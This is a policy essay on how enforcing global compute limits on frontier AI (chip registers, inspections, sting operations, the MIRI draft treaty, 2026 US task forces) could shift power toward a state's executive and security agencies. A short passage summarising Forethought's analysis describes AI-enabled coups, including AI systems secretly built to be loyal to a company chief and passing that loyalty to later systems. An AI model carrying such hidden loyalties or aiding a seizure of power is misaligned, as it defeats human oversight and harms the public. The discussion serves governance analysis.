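# Power concentration inside a state that polices global AI development

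## Global limits on AI and the checks on power inside the enforcing state

Global limits on AI are proposed rules that would cap or forbid the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, in every country. Even under an international body, states would do most of the policing because they have the police, courts and armies. An enforcing state would have to find and watch computer chips, data centres and researchers, both at home and abroad. The powers this requires could shift authority from the state's legislature, courts and public towards its leader and security agencies, and might make it easier for a small group to seize the state from within.

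### Why some people want limits, and why they start with computer chips

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023. Many respond to the risk of malicious use, since people could use advanced AI for cyber attacks or to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others respond to malfunction, which ranges from ordinary unreliability to the loss of human control over AI systems. Experts disagree about how likely or how near a loss of control is, and some think it could end in human extinction. Many of these researchers think national law is inadequate because harm from AI crosses borders, the hardware supply chain is global, and competition pushes each state to neglect safety.

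Public support for a slowdown draws on a wider set of complaints. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The paper lists concerns about lost jobs, inequality, the electricity that data centres use, and AI concentrating political control in the hands of the wealthy. Concentrated power is therefore both a reason people give for limiting AI and an objection to the means of limiting it.

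Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they can better understand and monitor what AI does. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) welcomes the proposal but expects promises to fail, because a company or country that holds itself to a stricter standard falls behind its rivals. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact can work without trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants an outright ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

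Most of the detailed proposals target compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to measure, whereas compute comes from physical chips. Scholefield and colleagues, quoting earlier work, call it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". An inspector can find a large data centre, a supplier can refuse to sell chips, and an auditor can count the operations. The chips also come from very few firms. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that ASML of the Netherlands alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Governments with leverage over these companies could track new chips from factory to data centre.

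The usual limit is a threshold on the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale. The European Union's AI Act classifies a model as a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare generally set lower thresholds, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

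A lower compute threshold brings more companies and laboratories under supervision, so the choice of threshold also affects how much of society the enforcer must watch. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capability. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to get harder as this happens, since more actors will have the means to break the rules.

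### Verification and enforcement

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Enforcement means stopping or punishing violations, by penalties, seizure, sanctions or force. An inspector who concludes from a data centre's power readings that someone is running a forbidden training job has verified a breach. An official who then cuts the electricity, confiscates the chips or prosecutes the owner is enforcing the agreement. In nuclear arms control, separate bodies do these two jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects and reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

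Verification and enforcement are less separate inside a country, because the same government often gathers the information and holds the power to punish. Some tools would even combine the two, such as a chip that checks its user's licence and stops working when the licence lapses. But they put pressure on different protections. Verification raises questions about privacy, secrecy and who may search what, while enforcement is more likely to raise questions about property, fair hearings and the use of force.

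Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international agreement into its rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical means such as chip tracking and on-site inspection. They analyse only the technical means and leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. They judge that governments could track every new AI chip, but they do not examine whether a court could review the tracking or a legislature could end it.

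### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No global regime of limits on frontier AI existed as of December 2026. The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's subsequent state visit to the United States, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) listed a communication channel for AI incidents and a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The White House announced the same arrangements but called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what either side would have to tell the other, according to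 Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xi asked for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, which Euronews presented as a refusal of global rules (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither government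 has explained how that would work.

Neither country accepted a cap on training, a foreign inspector or a penalty in any of these announcements. World leaders at the United Nations had called in September for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), writing in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, welcomed those calls but said the situation required practical solutions. No enforcer of global AI limits exists yet, so evidence about how one would behave has to come from the powers that people propose to give it and from older programmes of secrecy, surveillance and licensing.

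### Who holds power inside the enforcer

The executive is the head of government or state, plus the departments and agencies they direct. The security agencies are the intelligence services, the military and national police bodies. They are normally part of the executive, but they have their own secrets and interests, and a new programme can strengthen them without giving the leader more control over them.

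Domestic checks are the institutions and people that can stop or expose an abuse by the executive. Legislatures, courts and inspectors have formal authority to do so. Journalists, companies and individual officials can act less formally by publishing, refusing to cooperate or resigning. For example, a data-centre operator could contest a shutdown order in court, or an intelligence officer could refuse to carry it out.

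### Lawful shifts, backsliding and coups

People who warn that enforcing limits on AI would concentrate power may have different outcomes in mind, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The mildest form of power concentration is a lawful shift of authority. A legislature validly hands a decision to the executive, courts can still review how officials use it, and a later legislature can take it back. AI legislation already contains small examples. Scholefield and colleagues report that the EU AI Act leaves revisions of its compute threshold to the EU AI Office, and that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have left them to a state agency. Whoever revises the threshold decides which developers are supervised. Delegating that task transfers power, though there is a sensible reason to do it, since a parliament cannot pass a new statute every time algorithms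 improve.

Backsliding is the gradual removal of domestic checks by leaders who took office lawfully. Each step may be legal. In Hungary after 2010, Viktor Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority in parliament to write a new constitution and lower the retirement age for judges, which pushed many senior judges out at once. A state enforcing AI limits could backslide similarly if ministers began refusing data-centre licences to companies that backed the opposition, then moved appeals out of the ordinary courts to a panel of their own appointees.

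A coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group. Soldiers can carry one out, and so can a leader already in office, as President Alberto Fujimori of Peru did in April 1992 when he dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support. An AI-enabled coup is one that depends on advanced AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to attempt one.

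One of these outcomes can lead to another. Forethought, a research organisation, describes a government that uses loyal AI systems for surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents until the process ends in a coup by the executive. But evidence for one outcome may not support the others. Suppose a historian shows that legislatures tend to grant sweeping surveillance powers in a crisis. That would be evidence that a lawful shift is more likely under global limits on AI. It would be relevant to backsliding if officials also hid what they did or evaded review. It would be weak evidence for a coup, which requires people or machines willing to obey plainly illegal orders.

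### Power at home and power abroad

The division of power inside the enforcing state is separate from that state's power over other states. Nineteenth-century Britain ruled an empire while Parliament and the courts restrained its government at home. Conversely, an AI treaty between equals could leave no country dominant and still give every member's security agencies new authority over their own citizens. Forethought describes a scenario that links the two kinds of power, in which fast AI progress gives one country an extreme lead over the rest, and a group that seized that country might be able to control the others as well.

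How much enforcement would weaken checks on power depends partly on the enforcer's political system. In a democracy, it could weaken courts that rule against the government, legislatures that the opposition can win, and a press that publishes leaks. Proposals often name China as a co-enforcer; a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research nonprofit, would have China and the United States jointly lead a coalition. The Communist Party already directs China's courts, legislature and armed forces, so moving authority from the legislature to the leader would change little. When the National People's Congress abolished presidential term limits in 2018, only two of its nearly 3,000 delegates voted against.

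A one-party state still has informal checks on power. Forethought points out that even dictators rely on other people: soldiers to apply force, civil servants to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going. In China, party rivals, military commanders and provincial officials can stall or refuse to cooperate. The question for China is whether AI enforcement would help the leader watch these people more closely or manage without them.

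Forethought says that an AI-enabled coup could happen in a democracy or an autocracy, but it analyzes countermeasures only for democracies. Joint enforcement by the United States and China would therefore need different safeguards in each country, and those for China are much less developed.

### From enforcement to a coup

The argument that enforcing AI limits could end in a coup joins four claims:

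1. Enforcement needs new powers. A state cannot police chips, data centres and researchers with the authority it has now.
2. The powers may widen. As the compute needed for dangerous AI falls, officials have reason to watch smaller facilities and more people, and they may find other uses for what they learn.
3. The powers may escape domestic checks. Secrecy, urgency or technical complexity could keep judges, legislators and reporters from seeing how officials use them.
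4. AI may let a few people use the powers alone. A leader with obedient AI systems would no longer depend on staff who can refuse an order.

Each claim could be true while the next is false. A state might acquire broad inspection powers and keep them under firm judicial control, or its security agencies might escape the control of the courts but still be full of people who would refuse to take part in a coup. A coup is therefore the least likely of the outcomes. The earlier developments could still do damage without the later ones, and a country could suffer years of backsliding without a coup.

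A coup could also happen without an enforcer. Forethought describes a company chief who has AI systems built to be secretly loyal to him or her, with that loyalty passing from one generation of systems to the next until it reaches the military. Global limits might make this kind of coup harder even as they strengthen the state. To show that enforcement raises the overall danger, a critic has to compare a world with an enforcer to one without limits on AI development. People already disagreed about this comparison in the 2023 debate on an AI pause.

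## The powers a state would need to enforce the limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), released by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025, is the most detailed public proposal for a global limit on AI. It contains fifteen articles of treaty text, with notes on how governments could carry them out. The treaty aims to stop everyone from building superintelligence until researchers can do it safely, which might take decades. Several other proposals set looser limits, so this one gives a fair idea of the broadest powers an enforcer would need. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse some of these powers.

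### What the draft would ban and what it would watch

The draft sorts training runs by how much computation they use and would ban any above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would stop work that companies were already doing. The limit would be 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement.

A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission. The developer would first have to disclose its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation, and could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

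An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, gave governments less control over these middle-sized runs. A run would have counted as approved if a new international agency did not respond or ask for more time within 30 days. The agency would also have kept information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. The November text requires explicit approval and gives all the information to the American and Chinese governments, for verification efforts that build on their intelligence agencies. American security agencies would therefore routinely receive information about American companies' training runs.

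Under the draft, owners would also have to declare any cluster of connected or neighbouring AI chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, but three standard eight-chip servers in one building would have to be declared. Governments would update their registers of these clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips.

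Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are, under supervision. Chips in clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to a supervised facility, and their owners could use them remotely. The authors think this is a modest burden because many organisations already rent computing that way.

### Why the line is at sixteen chips

The 16-chip limit comes from asking how long someone with undeclared chips would need to break the training rules. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 working with 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, which gives:

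- 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days, to reach the level that needs permission
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years, to reach the banned level

Someone with 16 hidden chips could thus carry out a week-long training run without the required approval. To reach the banned level, they would have to run the chips secretly for two years, which the paper describes as impractical.

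Larger clusters are much faster, and the draft's timetable for finding them follows from that:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When officials should have found all larger clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

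The deadline for each size of cluster is roughly when a cluster that size could finish a banned training run if it started on day 1. On that day, officials would go to the biggest data centres to stop anyone removing chips, while aircraft or satellites watched for suspicious activity. By day 10, officials would be working through suppliers' records. By day 100, they would be moving smaller clusters into supervised buildings, and they would still be searching for clusters of 16 to 100 chips into the second year.

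Under the proposal, governments are expected to know where clusters of more than 1,000 chips are by the time the agreement takes effect, so they would have to start tracking them earlier. A legislature might therefore be asked for surveillance powers before it had voted on the treaty that justified them.

The text also sets conflicting deadlines. One article gives each country 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, while the timetable allows two years for the smallest ones. A government that had missed some small clusters would be in breach of that article from day 121, so it would have a reason to search more aggressively than the timetable suggests.

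### How officials would find the chips

The draft assigns the domestic search to "domestic authorities" without naming them. The table lists the agencies that now do the most similar work in the United States. The last column gives the draft's own ratings.

| Tool | Likely US agency | Cluster sizes at which it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Commerce Department | Very useful at every size from 16 up |
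| Sales records | Commerce Department | Very useful from 1,000 up; some use at 16 and 100 |
| Inspections | Commerce Department, or the FBI with a warrant | Very useful from 100 up; some use at 16 |
| Power data | Energy Department, with electricity companies | Some use from 10,000 up |
| Interviews | FBI | Very useful from 100 up; some use at 16 |
| Informants | Justice Department, or a new office | Some use at every size from 16 up |
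| Sting operations | FBI and Homeland Security Investigations | Very useful at 16 and 100 |
| Black-market monitoring | Homeland Security Investigations and intelligence agencies | Very useful at 16 and 100; some use at 1,000 |

**Mandatory reporting** would cover the location, type and number of an owner's chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Most reports would come from organisations doing nothing wrong, including university laboratories, hospitals and start-ups. Officials could see from the register which organisations in the country were able to do serious AI work.

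**Sales records** would expose owners who had not reported. Officials would collect several years of records from chip designers such as Nvidia and server makers such as Dell, then compare them with the register. The records would also name people who own too few chips to be covered, such as someone who bought two for a legal project. The draft asks governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, because someone could build a forbidden cluster through separate purchases.

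**Inspections** would settle whether a suspected building contained a cluster, because the server racks and cooling equipment in a large data centre are obvious to anyone inside. If the suspicion was wrong, the inspector would still have seen inside a private factory or office.

Monitoring **power data** would affect companies that have nothing to do with AI. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts around the clock, and so do some smelters, paper mills and large hospitals. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had turned it into a secret data centre. The method fails for small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that 100 chips use about 100 kilowatts, much like an ordinary mid-sized business, and the United States has millions of those. Collecting all their electricity records would be a large invasion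 of privacy that uncovered very few clusters.

**Interviews** would extend well beyond AI researchers. The draft mentions data-centre operators, hardware sellers and the technicians who install cooling systems. Few of them would be suspects, but the FBI would learn about their employers, customers and colleagues from their answers.

The draft would protect **whistleblowers** from retaliation and void contracts that tried to silence them. Officials and contractors would qualify as well as company staff, so a whistleblower could expose a government's own secret AI project. But the protection applies to people who report violations of the agreement or activities that risk human extinction. An official who revealed that colleagues were using the chip register against the opposition would not clearly qualify.

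In **sting operations**, undercover officers would pose as chip buyers or sellers, or join smuggling networks. They would target people assembling small hidden clusters, but would probably also encounter legal buyers of second-hand hardware, whose messages could end up in police files.

**Black-market monitoring** would cover chip repair shops and informal resale as well as smugglers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Intelligence agencies would have good reason to follow that trade abroad, and much of it passes through domestic dealers.

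The draft also includes gentler tools. A government could buy chips from their owners, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to a supervised site. The draft rates such programmes as very useful for small clusters. Officials could also use software updates to track chips' locations, but owners could decline the updates.

The listed powers become more like police work as the clusters get smaller. A government could find most large data centres from company reports, sales records and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and none below that size. For clusters of 100 chips or fewer, the draft relies on undercover officers and surveillance of resale.

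The smaller clusters also have many more owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100s need. Many of these hold no AI chips, but lowering the search threshold from 10,000 chips to 100 would probably still multiply the number of sites by twenty or thirty. Most AI chips sit in a few large facilities, so this last stage of the search would intrude on the most people while finding the fewest chips.

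### What the US government can already do

The US Commerce Department already requires licences to export advanced AI chips to many countries, and its agents investigate smuggling. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that these controls affect harmless uses as well as the military uses they target. They suggest that the government might not need such sweeping bans if it could check how foreign buyers used the chips.

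These controls apply to some activity inside the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee in its own office. But export law governs what goes to foreign countries and foreign nationals, so it gives the Commerce Department no general authority over an American university that buys 24 chips and uses them on campus.

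A president came close to creating a domestic register without a new statute. In October 2023 Joe Biden used the 1950 Defense Production Act to order the Commerce Department to collect reports on very large clusters. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, which is some 6,000 times higher than the draft's threshold. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress did not vote on either decision, so a president could create or end at least part of the reporting system alone.

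Statutes already give the US government extensive powers over other industries. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and that slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal inspectors present. A 1998 law requires American companies to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, but inspectors need a warrant if an owner refuses them entry. The government could also take control of chips through eminent domain, its power to seize private property for public use, but it would have to pay for them.

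Unlike nuclear plants and slaughterhouses, data centres handle their customers' emails, medical records and business secrets, so an inspector with access to a computing cluster might learn about everyone who uses it. To limit this, the draft tells inspectors to take only what they need and allows more automated checks at sensitive sites.

Courts have already restrained one attempt to collect data on electricity use. In early 2024 the Energy Department's statistics agency used an emergency procedure to demand this data from cryptocurrency miners, whose sites look much like data centres to a utility. An industry group and a mining company sued, and the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had received. The programme was small and its claim to urgency was weak. A judge might be more lenient if the government said human survival was at stake.

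To carry out the whole draft, the government would need powers that these laws do not provide. It would have to make large training runs a crime, require permission for middle-sized ones, compel owners of small clusters to register and move their chips, and admit Chinese inspectors to American companies. Congress would probably have to pass new laws to grant most of these powers.

### The task forces of autumn 2026

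The Trump administration set up two bodies in autumn 2026 that could take on some of this work. On 4 October the president announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said the Force would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

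Clayton's main job is to coordinate the country's intelligence agencies. In his new role, he also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). This gives a security official more influence over a civilian industry, but the shift occurs within the executive branch and takes no formal authority from Congress or the courts.

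The Justice Department followed in early November with its own Super Intelligence Task Force. The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House Force, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026). According to Bonk's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its stated task is to keep "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology, which covers American citizens as well as foreign spies.

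On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, wants these companies to limit what their AI agents may do, monitor the effects in real time and welcome independent testing. Prosecutors commonly consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges and what penalty to seek, so the guidance gives companies a reason to adopt these practices even where no statute requires them.

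Little is publicly known about either body's legal powers. Their known work consists of consulting, coordinating and enforcing existing law, and a president cannot create new crimes by setting up a task force. Neither body is a small version of a global enforcer. But if Congress did pass limits on AI, the administration would already have a structure connecting the intelligence director to federal prosecutors, and it would be convenient to give the new powers to the people in it.

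### Lighter designs

Researchers have proposed ways to check large AI projects without searching for every small cluster. Baker and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation RAND, limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the draft's assumed speed, 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the amount the draft would ban. Their design therefore could not enforce the draft's limits, but it would leave most universities and small companies alone.

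They describe six largely independent ways, or "layers", to check what a data centre is doing:

1. Security features inside the chips could record traces of their work for confidential analysis.
2. Network taps, devices on the cables between chips, could compare the traffic with what the operator had declared.
3. Sensors could measure power use, and a trusted computer could repeat samples of the declared work to see whether the totals matched.
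4. Whistleblowers could report violations.
5. Inspectors could interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies could gather evidence on their own.

The first three would check the machines, and their designers hope to do this without letting inspectors read the models, code or data. For example, an operator might prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing anything else about it. The same equipment could support much milder rules than a ban, such as requiring developers to test whether a model can help with weapons before they release it widely.

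Most of that equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the hardware layers until engineers solve a long list of problems, while governments could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies with little preparation. A state that adopted even a light limit soon would therefore depend heavily on informants and spies. The design that best protects privacy takes the longest to build, so a state facing a sudden crisis would be more likely to use intrusive methods.

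Baker and colleagues recognise that verification could centralise information and power. They recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing and vetting the monitoring devices thoroughly. They suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of any device that could also be used to punish, for example by disabling chips. They also warn that governments could abuse better lie-detection technology if they used it in interviews.

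*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly found that most of the methods it examined would need years of development. It also found that physical access could often substitute for them. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that nobody removed any. Future chips might prove their location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world. This would reveal only a chip's general position and would not require a visit, but it would work only if nobody extracted the secret key that identifies the chip.

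Scher and Thiergart also like a fairly simple restriction on network connections. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out much less. A regulator could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still run existing models but would be of little use in a large training run. The regulator would need to inspect the cables but not the code or the users' conversations.

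They prefer to track chips from the factory rather than look for secret data centres. Tracking puts most of the burden on a few manufacturers and distributors, but it works less well for chips already in use. According to the survey, developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites. A violator could split a large run among data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so governments might have to monitor relatively small sites even under a limit meant for very large projects.

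### Which powers depend on a strict ban

To enforce almost any limit on training, a government would need to know who has the largest clusters, which requires reports from owners and records from suppliers. It would also need ways to check how those owners use their chips and to find undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues' light design includes all of these powers. Even the mildest regime would therefore give the executive a list of major AI facilities and a reason to have intelligence agencies monitor domestic industry.

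The need to search for small clusters, by contrast, depends on how low the cap is. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with two 2025 plans, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, that would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. At the draft's assumed speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would take 32 years to reach that level, and one of 10,000 would take more than three years. Under the draft's cap of 10²⁴, the smaller cluster would need 12 days and the larger one 28 hours. A government with the higher cap could ignore small clusters for now and would have little use for sting operations against people with a few dozen chips.

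The higher cap would not remove the risk from large hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a determined state could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the larger number would be difficult. A secret cluster of 100,000 could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. Intelligence agencies would still need to look for such sites, but they would mostly be watching other governments and very large companies.

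A plan can require prior permission without imposing a strict ban. Both 2025 plans would require licences for training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and they would also regulate computing facilities by speed. Miotti and colleagues start at 10¹⁷ operations a second, roughly 100 H100s, and Aguirre starts at ten times that. A plan with a generous cap on training can therefore still put fairly small facilities under a licensing authority, so both thresholds matter when assessing its effect on domestic power.

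Compulsory relocation, close monitoring of resale and restrictions on AI research are all harder to justify without the draft's low cap. The draft restricts research because better algorithms would let people do more with the computing they were still allowed. A government could avoid these powers by setting the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, but it would have to permit much more capable AI. It might also have to lower the cap later and search for small clusters then.

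## How monitoring could spread from data centres to researchers and ordinary computers

Regulators try to limit what AI can do by capping training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The cap works only while training a dangerous model takes more compute than the cap allows, and the amount required falls as researchers find better training methods and data. To continue to prevent developers from reaching the same capability, an enforcer would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips or restrict research that reduces the compute needed. If it did neither, it would have to accept that the cap will eventually fail.

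### How a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes exactly 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement starts. After *t* years it takes 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ. The requirement reaches 10²² FLOP when 3ᵗ = 100, which gives:

*t* = ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

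The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them. At the start, training the dangerous model on those chips would take two years. After 4.2 years it would take about a week, and the run would be small enough to need no permission.

The enforcer could lower the chip allowance so that undeclared hardware always needed two years. The allowance would then also have to fall threefold a year, reaching a single H100 after two and a half years. After 4.2 years it would be a sixth of an H100, roughly the raw speed of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022. The card's small memory makes it poorly suited to training a large model, but by then the enforcer would have reason to worry about home computers.

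Hardware also gets cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before. At that rate, the computing power of 16 H100 chips, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $170,000 after 4.2 years.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold on its own. That equals nearly two years of average progress, and an enforcer might get little warning of the next such invention.

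### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold when later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

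Aaron Scher, a co-author of the draft agreement, examined models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. He tracked the least compute that anyone had used to reach each level of performance on a set of tests. That minimum fell sixteenfold a year in the median result and about sixtyfold in his weighted average. After considering other evidence, he estimated a twentyfold fall a year, with a range from twofold to two-hundredfold. He had previously believed the threefold rate that the draft uses.

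All these numbers are uncertain. Scher's rates for individual performance levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that companies often do not disclose how much compute they use, and that developers may tune models to do well on tests without improving them as much at real work.

Scher's figures also measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. They can do this partly by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities using 3% of the training compute. If a ban began before anyone had built a dangerous model, a violator would have nothing dangerous to copy, so the compute requirement would probably fall more slowly than Scher's figures suggest. The faster rates would be more relevant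 if a dangerous model already existed and outsiders could use it.

A compute cap might itself slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that work better at larger scales. Developers got more from them as compute budgets grew about fourfold a year, and a cap would end that growth. Epoch AI calculates from these results that the compute requirement fell only about 2.2-fold a year. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about large models are a long extrapolation. Models have also improved recently without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks this is probably due to better data, and a cap would do little to stop that kind of improvement.

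The choice of rate makes a large difference to the timetable:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to become 10²² | Time until one H100 could do the run in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as Epoch AI calculates it | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 3-fold | Draft agreement | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
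| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2 years | 1.2 years |
| 20-fold | Scher's overall view | 1.5 years | 11 months |

Progress may have sped up since these estimates. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Developers can also lower the loss by using more compute, so compute requirements are not necessarily falling seven times faster, but the change is a reason to doubt that rates from before 2026 will hold.

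### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. They look for it in three tasks: controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. As the threshold falls, the search for hidden chips fails first. Controlling known chips gets more expensive, but officials can still cut the power to a facility of any size. Tracking new chips remains possible as long as only a few factories can make them.

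Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection stops working below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner is not trying to hide them. A site that large has cooling towers or big chiller plants, which stand out on a fairly small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips could be mistaken for a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Ownership records help, but researchers at Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. They also acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

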